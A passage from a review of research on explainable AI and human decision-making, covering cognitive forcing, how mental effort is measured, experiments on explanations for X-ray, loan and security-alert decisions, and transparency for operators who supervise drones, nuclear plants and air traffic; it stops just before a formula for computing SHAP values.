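Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which is meant to stop people from accepting advice without some thought. People may have to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, or wait before they see an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach in 2021 with the food photos. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing made people accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might reject the most effective one.

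Forcing people to decide first does not always reduce overreliance. In Spillner and colleagues' 2026 experiment on predicting student dropout, people who had to do so accepted more of the AI's mistakes. How easily people could check the explanations doesn't account for the difference between this result and that of the food-photo experiment. Fok and Weld class the food-photo explanations as impossible to verify, and the highlighted student data did not show who would drop out either.

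One possible reason comes from the cost-benefit account. Vasconcelos and colleagues think that forcing works by making it harder to rely on the AI. Answering first adds work before the advice appears, but people can then switch to the AI's answer as easily as ever. A design that slows down the switch might work better, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

Fok and Weld warn that forcing can make decisions slower, more tiring and less satisfying, and they suggest that explanations people can easily check would reduce this burden. They also describe a more radical design in which the AI makes no recommendation and instead presents evidence for and against several options, so people must weigh the evidence themselves.

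## Whether explanations reduce mental effort in decision tasks

An explanation gives people something extra to read, so it reduces mental effort only if it replaces other work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan officer who sees only the model's verdict spends 60 seconds on each application, including 25 seconds searching the form for whatever led the model to reject it. A list of the three most influential features takes 15 seconds to read. She finishes in 50 seconds if the list makes the search unnecessary, but needs 75 if she still searches the form to be safe.

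A colleague who accepts every verdict without looking for reasons does no searching that the list could save him, so reading it can only add to his work. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on what people do without one as well as on how clear it is. The cost-benefit account of overreliance implies that an easy explanation may even lead people to check advice they would otherwise have simply accepted, which takes more effort but may improve the decision.

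Researchers have more often assumed than tested that explanations reduce mental effort. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, searched five databases and found 2,814 potentially relevant publications. Only 17 discussed or examined how explanations affect cognitive load, and five of those had tested it with people.

### Three kinds of cognitive load

The psychologist John Sweller and his colleagues developed cognitive load theory from the 1980s onwards to explain why some teaching materials are harder to learn from than others. The theory starts from the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few pieces of information at once, and it distinguishes three kinds of load.

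Intrinsic load comes from the task itself and grows with the number of things people must consider together. A loan officer has to weigh income against the size and length of the loan, because none of these means much alone. Extraneous load comes from poor presentation, which may make her look back and forth between a chart and a form or work out what a colour stands for. Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, such as noticing that the model tends to misjudge self-employed applicants, which will help her with later cases.

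An explanation can reduce one kind of mental effort while increasing another. A chart of SHAP scores may leave an officer with fewer facts to weigh but make her work to read the chart. Herm cites an earlier study in which people misinterpreted SHAP's output because of its colours or the additional information it displayed. An officer who thinks hard about the model's reasons may end the day as tired as one who struggled with a bad chart, so a single rating of effort cannot distinguish between them, even though only the first has learned anything.

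Herm also draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when information comes in a form that suits the task. A bar chart may work well for seeing which feature counted most, but poorly for working out how much the risk would fall if the loan were six months shorter. The effort needed to understand an explanation therefore depends partly on what people want to do with it.

### How researchers measure effort

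The simplest way to measure mental effort is to ask one question after each task. Herm asked people to rate their mental effort from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Cau and Spano used the Single Ease Question, which asks how easy or difficult the task was on a seven-point scale. The two questions are not quite equivalent, since a decision may seem easy because someone understood it well or because the AI's answer left them with no reason to think about it.

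Ratings also depend on what people compare the task with. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) gave three groups charts of differing complexity, and each person saw only one chart. The most complex chart took significantly longer to read, but ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between groups. They suggest that all the charts seemed demanding to people who seldom read any, which left little room at the top of the scale, and that nobody had an easier or harder version to compare theirs with.

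The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from the 1980s, is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose which contributed more to their workload. These choices determine each scale's weight in the overall score. An overall score can hide opposite changes, such as less time pressure but more frustration, and physical demand hardly matters to someone reading a medical scan. Researchers therefore often drop the weights or use only a few of the questions, which makes their results harder to compare.

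Time is more objective but no easier to interpret. Someone who takes longer may be confused by the explanation or checking it carefully, and someone who finishes quickly may have understood it or given up. Herm notes this ambiguity, including that short times could indicate overreliance. Time and rated effort also don't always agree. In Herm's experiment, people rated similar examples as less demanding than counterfactuals but spent about ten seconds longer on them.

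Eye trackers record where people look, how long their gaze rests on each point and how wide their pupils are. These measures don't depend on people's ability to judge their own effort, but things other than effort also affect them. Pupils respond to brightness, and an explanation gives people more to look at, so they may look at more points even if they find the decision easier. Herm recommends combining such measures with ratings, since eye movements reflect processes that people may not notice in themselves.

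Less effort is no benefit if people also make worse decisions, so some researchers combine effort and performance in one score. The education researchers Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer introduced a measure called mental efficiency:

E = (z_performance − z_effort) / √2

Each z is how many standard deviations a score is above or below the study's average. If officers with an explanation perform 0.5 standard deviations above average and their effort is 0.3 below, their efficiency, E, is (0.5 + 0.3)/√2, or 0.57. If their effort is instead 0.9 above average, E is (0.5 − 0.9)/√2, or −0.28. On a graph of performance against effort, E is the distance from the line where the two are equal, and the √2 comes from that line's slope.

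An efficiency score of zero is the average for one study, so a positive score shows only that a condition did better than the others in that study, which may all have been bad. The formula also gives a standard deviation of effort the same weight as one of performance. If performance falls by 0.3 standard deviations and effort falls by 0.9, the efficiency score is still 0.42. A hospital would be unlikely to consider that an improvement if the lower performance meant missed tumours.

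### A model in which the amount of explanation matters

*Beyond the Black Box*, published in the journal *Management Science*, presents a mathematical model that suggests explanations may save effort or improve decisions, depending on how much they explain. The model's main assumptions are that the decision maker has limited mental capacity but can adjust how to use it, that the machine's recommendations are imperfect, and that explanations change how good the decision maker believes the machine's predictions to be.

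At low levels of explainability, the model predicts that people will decide as accurately and rely on the machine as before, but with less mental effort. At higher levels, it predicts that accuracy will improve because people accept fewer wrong recommendations, although they also reject more correct ones. For example, a short reason may settle a question that a loan officer would otherwise have puzzled over, without changing her decision. A detailed explanation gives her grounds to doubt some of the machine's advice, and she then has to think those cases through.

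High levels of explainability can also increase mental effort, along with time and fatigue. In the model, this happens when the decision maker has little time for a complex task and doubts the machine's quality, which is when people most need an explanation. Explanations make a greater relative difference when people have less spare mental capacity, when the task is complex enough, or when less is at stake.

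These results are deduced from assumptions, not observed, and it's unclear where a real explanation would fall on the scale. A list of three SHAP scores might count as a low level for a data scientist and a high one for a customer. But if the model is right, two of the benefits claimed for XAI may conflict, because the explanations that reliably save effort don't improve decisions, and those that do may require more effort.

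### Explanations of chest X-rays

Herm found some of the clearest reductions in effort. Herm recruited 271 prospective physicians online and analysed the answers of 246, most of whom had little or no experience with AI. Each participant judged whether six chest X-rays showed COVID-19. One X-ray came without an explanation, and the other five each came with a different kind of explanation, in random order. The AI being explained had classified about 96% of its test images correctly, but participants did not know how accurate it was.

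| Type of explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers | Average time | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds | −0.34 |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds | −0.15 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds | −0.11 |
| Similar examples | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds | −0.08 |
| Why the model did not give another answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds | 0.23 |
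| Why the model gave its answer | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds | 0.34 |

The efficiency scores come from an adapted formula that also accounts for time. All five kinds of explanation significantly reduced reported effort. The most effective one marked the part of the X-ray that had mattered to the AI's classification, and people who saw it took less than half as long as they did without an explanation. The global explanation saved the least effort. Herm suggests that it may contain too much information for people who aren't machine learning experts, but could become more useful with training.

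Herm doesn't say whether people in the condition without explanations saw the AI's verdict. They were right 49% of the time, about as often as by guessing, which would be surprising if they had seen the verdicts of such an accurate model and followed even some of them. If they saw only the X-ray, and the explanations gave away the AI's answer, the experiment compared explained AI with no AI. Much of the reduction in mental effort could then come from the answer itself. The ranking of the five explanations would still be informative, but it can't show that any of them requires less effort than seeing the AI's verdict without an explanation.

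Herm also used only two X-rays for each kind of explanation, one of an infected patient and one of a healthy patient, and each participant saw one of the two. An unusually clear image could make the explanation shown with it seem better than it was. A physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Herm also found that people gave more correct answers when they reported less effort, with a correlation of −0.86. This figure appears to relate the seven points on the effort scale to the share of correct answers at each point. Averaging in this way removes most of the differences between individual answers, which can make the relationship look stronger than it is. The correlation also doesn't show that lower effort led to better answers, since an obvious case would both take less effort and be more likely to be answered correctly.

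### Comparisons with AI-only support

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) used a clearer baseline. Its 28 participants, about 60% of them radiologists, judged whether ultrasound images showed healthy breast tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. There were five stages of ten images each. Participants had no help in the first stage and saw the AI's diagnosis in the second. The third stage added the probability of each diagnosis, the fourth also marked where the tumour seemed to be, and the fifth distinguished between areas the AI had marked with high and low confidence.

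After each stage, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale, one about how mentally demanding the task was and one about how stressed they felt. Rezaeian and colleagues took both from the NASA-TLX. They then compared the last three stages with the second, in which people had the AI's diagnosis but no explanation:

| Added to the AI's diagnosis | Change in mental demand | Change in stress |
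|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Probabilities and tumour location | −0.18 | +0.39 |
| Probabilities and tumour location, with levels of confidence | −0.11 | +0.21 |

None of the changes in mental demand was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small for this to be strong evidence that explanations make no difference. Based on the reported p-values, each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest decrease or increase.

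Only one change in stress was significant, a rise of 0.39 points when the AI first marked the tumour's location (p = 0.015). Rezaeian and colleagues attribute it to the effort of interpreting a new kind of information. But they tested six changes, and the rise would not be significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. Stress also differs from cognitive load. A clinician may feel more stressed because a marked tumour makes a possible cancer harder to ignore, even if the mark saves her from searching the image.

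Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have made the later stages feel easier, and fatigue may have made them feel harder. The study cannot separate these effects from those of the explanations. Mental demand with the most detailed explanations was slightly lower than with AI-only support and 0.07 points higher than in the previous stage, although Rezaeian and colleagues say in their discussion that these explanations increased it. They cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, which likewise found no significant difference in load between people with explanations and people with AI-only support.

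Cau and Spano's loan experiment also had a group with AI-only support, which allows the same comparison with 288 people. The paper does not report that explanations in general reduced load. The model's confidence had a clearer effect. People rated decisions 0.41 points easier on the seven-point scale when the model was confident (scores of 68% to 85%) than when it was unsure (9% to 43%).

The applications with high scores may have been easier for people to judge whether or not they saw the score, so this result doesn't show that seeing a high score saved effort. Each score was tied to a particular application, and the main session had only eight. To separate the effect of the score from the effect of the application, an experiment would have to show the same application to different people with different scores.

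Counterfactuals gave a more promising result in an exploratory analysis. People who received them reported less load when the AI's prediction was correct (estimated interaction 0.48 points, p = 0.0009). However, Cau and Spano describe the group without AI as their baseline, so the estimate doesn't directly measure how much counterfactuals reduce load compared with AI support without explanations. Explanations that showed similar examples had no such effect, although the screen looked nearly the same.

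Participants also rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than feature attributions. If the reduction in mental effort is real, people can find an explanation hard to understand and still find that it makes the decision easier.

Cau and Spano expected the mental load of explanations to depend on a personality trait called need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy demanding mental activity. They measured it with six statements, such as one about preferring complex problems to simple ones, and split participants at the middle score into a low group of 143 and a high group of 145. When people had explanations, the two groups' mental load differed by only 0.08 points (p = 0.47). An analysis using the full range of scores led to the same conclusion.

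In an earlier nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking less, found the task significantly more demanding. Cau and Spano suggest that loan decisions may be hard enough to hide such differences, because they involve 11 features and an unfamiliar subject. They also doubt that need for cognition reliably predicts how people respond to AI. So far, banks have little reason to tailor explanations to this trait in their staff.

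### How much a reader has to process

Abdul and colleagues developed COGAM, a method that estimates how much a reader must take in from each part of a chart. Developers usually try to make an explanation easier by including fewer features. COGAM combines two kinds of inherently interpretable model. A sparse linear model gives each of a few features a single weight. A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For house prices, the curve could show that an extra room adds little value to a small house but a lot to a large one. A GAM is usually more accurate, but a reader may have to read a dozen curves.

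Abdul and colleagues divide each curve into visual chunks, the sections between the points where it changes direction. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. They drew on psychological research that found people take longer to understand a line graph when its trend reverses more often. COGAM simplifies a GAM by smoothing its curves, replacing each of the straightest ones with a single weight, and dropping the features that are least informative about the outcome. It does this to varying degrees, giving the developer a range of models from simple to accurate.

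To compare curves with weights, the researchers asked 305 people to study and memorise charts of house prices, and timed them. Some features appeared as curves, some as straight-line graphs and some as bars that showed only a weight. The results give a rough formula for cognitive load:

load ∝ C + 1.8 × L + 1.2 × B

Here C is the number of curved chunks, L the number of straight-line graphs and B the number of bars. Abdul and colleagues print 0.686 as the last weight, but that seems to be the weight of a bar relative to a straight-line graph. Their fitted equation gives about 1.2 relative to a curved chunk. For example, a hypothetical GAM with eight curves of four chunks each has a load of 32. If COGAM keeps two of the curves, turns four into bars and drops two, the load is about 13.

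Chunk counts are only a rough guide to reading time. Together with people's age and how accurately they remembered the chart, they accounted for about a third of the variation in reading time (on a logarithmic scale). Oddly, a straight line also counts for more than a section of a curve. Abdul and colleagues suggest this is because people take in several sections of a curve together.

How much accuracy a simpler chart loses depends on the data. Abdul and colleagues tested COGAM on four data sets, two of house prices, one of concrete strength and one of wine quality. On some, a model could be about as accurate as the full GAM and as easy to read as the sparse linear model. On others, accuracy fell steadily as the chart became simpler. On one of the housing data sets, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM, so the GAM's extra curves would have taken more effort to read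 without improving accuracy.

The researchers then tested one favourable case with 398 people, each of whom studied a sparse linear model, a COGAM or a full GAM of house prices. People read the first two in about the same time, significantly faster than the GAM, and remembered them better. But when participants could see the chart again and had to work out how changing one feature would alter the price, those with the GAM made the smallest errors and those with the sparse linear model made the largest. One person with the COGAM complained that the weights left them "doing a large portion of the math".

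This fits the idea that an explanation has to suit its purpose. Bars are quick to read, but people who want to know what would happen under different conditions have to calculate it themselves, whereas they can read the answer off a curve. Bars would therefore score better on reading time alone, even though they make this question harder to answer.

The experiment shows that some explanations take less effort than others, but not that any of them makes a decision easier, because every participant had an explanation. Participants also didn't have to decide whether to follow an AI's advice. They were unusually good at reading charts, since most of the 1,858 people who attempted the study failed its entry test. Even the simplest of the three charts might be too demanding for many ordinary users.

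Slightly longer explanations can be easier to understand than the shortest ones. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people to rate explanations of credit decisions that mentioned one, two or three features. Participants rated explanations with one feature understandable less than 75% of the time, compared with more than 80% for those with two or three. They found two features slightly more understandable than three. They rated the explanations detailed enough about 35% of the time with one feature, 50% with two and 60% with three.

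Liedeker and colleagues did not measure effort or include people who received no explanation, so their results don't show whether explanations save work. They do suggest a reason that cutting an explanation to the minimum could backfire. If a refused applicant reads only that the loan was too long, she may wonder what else counted and have to work it out herself.

### When less effort means less checking

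A fall in effort is welcome if an explanation spares people a pointless search. It is worrying if they have simply stopped checking the AI's advice. Cau and Spano's results for the eight loan applications show how similar the two can look. The table groups them by whether the model was confident and whether it was right:

| AI's prediction | Number of applications | Correct decisions | Average reported load (1 to 7) |
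|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2 | 85% to 90% | 3.1 to 3.3 |
| Unsure and right | 3 | 44% to 71% | 3.7 to 3.8 |
| Confident and wrong | 2 | 15% to 27% | 3.3 to 3.4 |
| Unsure and wrong | 1 | 28% | 3.5 |

When the model was confident but wrong, people made the wrong choice at least 73% of the time, yet they rated the decision nearly as easy as when the model was confident and right. People found decisions harder when the model was unsure, but the extra effort did not guarantee better judgement. In the three cases where the model was unsure but right, between 29% and 56% of people rejected its advice.

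Herm suspects that the easiest explanations in the X-ray experiment encouraged overreliance. That would fit the short times, but Herm did not measure reliance and left it to future research to test whether people would notice incorrect recommendations. Answers that people rated as extremely low in effort were less accurate than the general trend would suggest. Herm thinks people may become careless when a task demands too little of them, but few answers had such low ratings, so the result could also be due to chance.

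Rezaeian and colleagues conclude more firmly that high AI confidence reduced clinicians' accuracy, and they blame overreliance. But their results table probably contains an error. It lists a drop of 1.5 percentage points for high confidence, with a p-value of 0.020, and a drop of 8.7 points for low confidence, with a p-value of 0.675. If both p-values were correct, the first estimate would be about 30 times as precise as the second, yet the estimates for high and low confidence are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Swapping the p-values makes them about equally precise for accuracy too. If the p-values were indeed swapped, accuracy fell on the images the AI was unsure about, which may have been harder, and there is no evidence that high confidence reduced accuracy.

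Doing less work isn't always a mistake. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who were given explanations skipped the source documents more often, but they did not rely on significantly more of the AI's wrong predictions.

To tell harmless reductions in effort from harmful ones, researchers need to measure effort and performance separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose an explanation lowers effort by 0.5 standard deviations in both cases, while performance rises by 0.4 when the advice is right and falls by 1 when it is wrong. Mental efficiency is then 0.64 for right advice and −0.35 for wrong advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the overall score is 0.44, which looks like a success despite the harm from wrong advice.

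A useful explanation would reduce mental effort only when the AI's advice is right. Cau and Spano's counterfactuals came closest to this, because load fell when the AI was correct and people also followed its correct predictions more often. But this result comes from an exploratory analysis of eight loan applications, and it needs a planned experiment that directly compares counterfactuals with AI-only support.

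## Workload of operators who supervise automated systems

Drones, aircraft and reactors keep changing while an operator supervises them, so the operator usually can't stop to study an explanation the way a loan officer reviewing an application can. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* (2026) describes how automation often shifts people from controlling equipment by hand to watching screens, piecing information together and making decisions.

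Many operators watch several machines at once. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency* (2023) notes that automation can free one person to monitor several systems, but that adding more systems may overload the operator.

Failures are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. An operator may watch the system work correctly for hours and then have to understand a fault within seconds.

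### Why an explanation can come at a bad time

An operator most needs an explanation when something unexpected happens, which is often when she has the least time to read one. Suppose she checks six drones in turn for ten seconds each, so she sees every drone once a minute. One of them changes its route, and she takes 15 seconds to read why. The other five now go 75 seconds between checks. The delay hardly matters when nothing else is wrong, but if another drone is losing height, it could crash before she checks it.

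The explanation may still save the operator time overall if she no longer has to compare the map, the weather and the battery level to work out why the drone turned. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that displaying the relevant facts directly gives operators less to remember.

Explanations don't seem to make up for a lack of time. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, cite earlier experiments in which people used automated advice less accurately when they were under time pressure or had other tasks to do, even with more information about the automation's reasoning.

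Researchers can easily miss a short period of overload if an operator rates her workload only once, after a two-hour session, because two frantic minutes may barely affect her answer. A lower rating also isn't always an improvement. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes earlier research in which people performed best at moderate workload and made more errors when they were overloaded or bored. Reducing workload would help a controller with too many aircraft to handle, but it might make it even harder for someone struggling through a quiet night shift to stay alert.

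### Three levels of transparency

Researchers who study operators usually say "transparency" rather than "explanation", and they often call the automated system an "agent". In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues published the situation awareness-based agent transparency model in a report for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The model sets out what an operator needs to know about an agent at each of these stages.

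In an invented example, a drone has to photograph a damaged bridge and return with at least 20% of its battery left. It takes a northern route, although the route along the river is shorter.

| Level | What it covers | What the operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the agent is doing | Flying to the bridge by the northern route. Battery at 70%. |
| 2 | Why it is doing this | The river route is 3 km shorter, but a strong headwind there would use more battery. |
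| 3 | What will probably happen, and how certain this is | Return in 25 minutes with 26% battery, give or take 10 points, because the wind report is an hour old. |

With only level 1, the detour looks like a mistake, and the operator has to investigate or guess. Level 2 gives her a reason she can check against what she knows. If a colleague has just told her that the wind has dropped, she can send the drone along the river. Level 3 shows her that the battery could fall to 16%, below the minimum, so she may want a new wind report before the drone flies much further.

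Level 2 is closest to what most XAI researchers mean by an explanation. Level 1 resembles AI-only support, and the uncertainty in level 3 resembles the confidence scores that Haag counted as part of AI-only support. If people do better with all three levels than with level 1 alone, the improvement may come from the forecast in level 3 as well as the reasons in level 2.

### Managing several unmanned vehicles

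*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known test of the model. College students managed a team of unmanned vehicles in a simulated military task. For every mission, an agent recommended a main plan and an alternative, and the student chose which to carry out. The main recommendation was sometimes wrong.

Each student used three versions of the display. One showed the basic plan, a second added the agent's reasons, and the third also included the agent's forecast and how uncertain the forecast was. The information appeared as text, as changes to the vehicles on the map, and in a pie chart.

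Students performed best with all three levels, when they were most likely to follow the agent if it was right and overrule it if it was wrong. They didn't take longer to respond or report more workload. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which better performance came with longer response times and more workload. In one such experiment, by Helldin and colleagues, people classified targets more accurately when they could see how accurate and uncertain the sensors were, but they took longer and reported more workload.

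*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up, only partly repeated the result. It used much the same task but separated the forecast from its uncertainty. People again performed best with the most information, and their workload did not rise, but they took significantly longer to respond, according to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018).

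The extra time may have come from the new layout. Stowers and colleagues had moved most of the information from the map to a separate area below it, where people had to read text and a sliding scale. Even the simplest version they tested included the agent's reasons, so the follow-up can't show how much time or effort those reasons took.

Both experiments support the claim that people did better work for about the same effort, which is weaker than the claim of "reduced burden". This would be a gain under the mental efficiency formula, and an employer would probably welcome it, but the operator's job has not become less demanding.

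### What the wider research found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work published from 2000 to early 2021. They found 1,575 different papers and kept 17. Two found that more transparency increased workload, and four found that it reduced workload. Another measured workload without reporting the result. None of the others (at most ten) found a difference.

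In one of the two studies with an increase in workload, people's gaze rested longer on the display as it showed more information about a robot in their squad, which doesn't necessarily mean the work felt harder. In the other, people guided a robot through a maze, and the increase came mainly from the questionnaire's rating of physical demand. This is odd for a task done at a screen, and the researchers suggested that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

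There are also reasons to be cautious about the four reductions in workload. Two come from the same research team and the same task, in which people supervised drones and sometimes had to steer them around hazards. In a third, people felt less workload when an automated wingman told them that it intended to support them and correct their errors. That message is reassuring, but it doesn't explain how the system reached its decision. The fourth study, of nuclear power plant operators, found a reduction in only two of its three experiments.

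Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency can improve performance "without the cost of added mental workload" when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work. The unmanned-vehicle experiments support the same weaker claim. For supervision, Van de Merwe and colleagues also expect transparency to reduce workload, but they base this mainly on the two related drone studies and two of the nuclear experiments. The robot maze study, which also involved supervision, found the opposite.

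This kind of count doesn't measure how large the effects were, and some of the studies that found no difference may have been too small to detect one. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and some studies reported too few statistics for van de Merwe and colleagues to pool the results.

Most participants were not operators either. Twelve studies used people without relevant expertise, typically students or local residents. Only four used experts. Two of these studied car drivers, and the other two studied airline pilots and licensed nuclear operators.

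### Operators with professional training

The nuclear study is especially useful because it used working crews in full-scale control room simulators. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson first tested transparency for small automatic systems, such as controllers and safety interlocks. In these two experiments, operators saw each system's activity displayed next to the component it controlled, had further detail on dedicated displays, and heard spoken reports. The operators found the work less complex, responded faster to faults and noticed more deviations from normal operation.

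In the third experiment, an agent ran procedures for the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current step, its alerts and its past actions. Workload ratings did not change, but operators noticed fewer deviations and checked the plant's information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators struggled to monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. If so, the displays interfered with the work they were meant to support, and the workload ratings did not reflect this.

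The experiments don't prove that separate displays were the cause, because the scope of the automation also changed from small components to the entire plant. An experiment could settle this by showing the same information about the same agent either within the main display or beside it.

In a more recent study of ship navigation, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 trained navigators to interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and performance but not mental workload.

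Security analysts have a different problem, the number of alerts they have to sort into real threats and false alarms. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) gave simulated alerts to 12 analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. An AI system made a recommendation for each alert, and each participant tried four kinds of explanation. Rajhans measured workload by NASA-TLX score.

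| Explanation of the recommendation | Workload (0 to 100) | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 37.5 | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 42.1 | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| Counterfactuals, some with sliders | 58.3 | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 49.6 | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Counterfactuals made people more accurate than confidence alone did, but they also raised workload by about 21 points. One analyst valued them as the clearest way to test the AI's logic, but an analyst with hundreds of alerts waiting may not be able to make that effort for each one. The written reasons were quick to read, though novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

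Every recommendation in this study came with some explanation. The confidence display was the closest to a recommendation alone, and it had the lowest workload of the four. The study therefore provides no evidence that fuller explanations reduce effort, although they may well improve decisions.

Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, acknowledges that the results are preliminary. Each person judged only four alerts with each kind of explanation, so the 17-point gap between the highest and lowest accuracy amounts to about 16 decisions out of 96. Rajhans also reports a single average for the analysts and students together, so the analysts' own workload could have been higher or lower.

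In a less formal test of transparency, described in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers commented aloud as two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, directed simulated traffic. The display marked which aircraft each agent had treated as relevant to its decision. Controllers could see that Hawk had taken into account the risk of one aircraft catching up with another, although the faster one was gaining at only 12 knots. At that rate, closing a gap of five nautical miles takes 25 minutes.

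The controllers had recognised that Hawk was too cautious, and the display showed them why. But spoken comments do not measure workload, and the controllers were observing the agents rather than handling traffic themselves. It is not yet known whether they could make the same diagnosis during a busy shift without neglecting other aircraft.

### Shorter explanations and detail on demand

The simplest remedy is to show operators less information. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief reason such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and how old the report was, such as one hour.

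The brief reason reduced uncritical acceptance and improved route choices without increasing reported workload. When the age of the report was added, people performed about as poorly as they had with no reason. Fog reported an hour ago may or may not have cleared, so the age gave them another question to resolve. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reasons then brought little benefit and seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency. Operators who already have the relevant facts may gain little from hearing them again.

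A display can also hide the detail until an operator asks for it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 undergraduates. For each mission, students chose between two unmanned vehicles after an automated system had recommended one. The recommendation was right 80% of the time. A simple display showed how much weight the system gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A detailed display also showed how the system had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered.

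When students could choose, they asked for the detailed display on only 41% of missions, although it appeared immediately and did not clutter the screen. In the first experiment, they asked for it more often on missions they had rated beforehand as hard. Having the choice did not make them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones in either experiment.

Letting students choose when to see more detail did not reduce their workload either. In the first experiment, they reported more workload when they could choose the display than when the computer chose it for them. Deciding whether to ask for more information may have taken effort. In the second experiment, students rated their workload after every mission, and the ratings did not differ significantly whether they had the simple display, the detailed display or a choice.

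The cost-benefit account of checking suggests that operators need detail most when the advice is wrong, but they often can't tell it is wrong until they have seen the detail. Asking for help on difficult missions is sensible, but it won't catch an error on a mission that looks easy.

Other studies are somewhat more favourable. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one in which people decided faster when they requested information as needed than when they had to step through all of it, with about the same accuracy. They requested detail on 68% of trials. In Rajhans's study, showing confidence with optional reasons gave the highest accuracy and took less effort than counterfactuals. But the workload score for this format was higher than that for written reasons that were always visible, so hiding the reasons behind a button did not clearly save effort.

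Some of the best evidence for reduced workload comes from displays that always show the detail. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled their experiments with earlier ones from their laboratory that used the same kind of task. On average, people with the detailed display reported less workload, made correct decisions faster and accepted more correct advice than people with the simple one. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they had a stronger tendency to agree with the system. They may therefore have saved some effort that they should have spent on checking.

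The task was also easier than real supervision. Students handled one mission at a time, with up to about 30 seconds for each and no other vehicles to watch. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that real operators face more complex information and more tasks at once, and that experts may use detail on demand differently from novices.

Designers can instead provide the explanation at a quieter time. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents an agent that records each conflict between aircraft, the strategy it chose and the resulting changes to their routes. Instructors and controllers can replay this history after a training scenario and compare the agent's choices with their own judgement. A controller who learns from a replay that the agent tends to be too cautious about slow catch-ups may need less explanation the next time the agent does this.

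This division of work seems sensible, but it is a design proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it lowers workload on shift. A replay also comes too late for the decision it explains, so operators would still need a short reason at the time, in a form that fits their existing displays. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, finds that current tools often fail to provide this. It lists explanations that are poorly integrated with analysts' tools, don't match the concepts analysts work with, and add overhead during a live investigation among the most persistent barriers.

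## What explanations cost to compute

Depending on the method, the computation that a post-hoc explanation adds to a prediction ranges from little more than one extra run of the model to more runs than any computer could finish. Counting runs lets us compare methods regardless of the model's size. If one run takes a thousandth of a second, a method that needs 5,000 runs takes about five seconds.

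### Exact Shapley values

SHAP averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known, but a program doesn't have to go through all the orders, because the effect of adding a feature depends only on which other features are already known. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the resulting formula:

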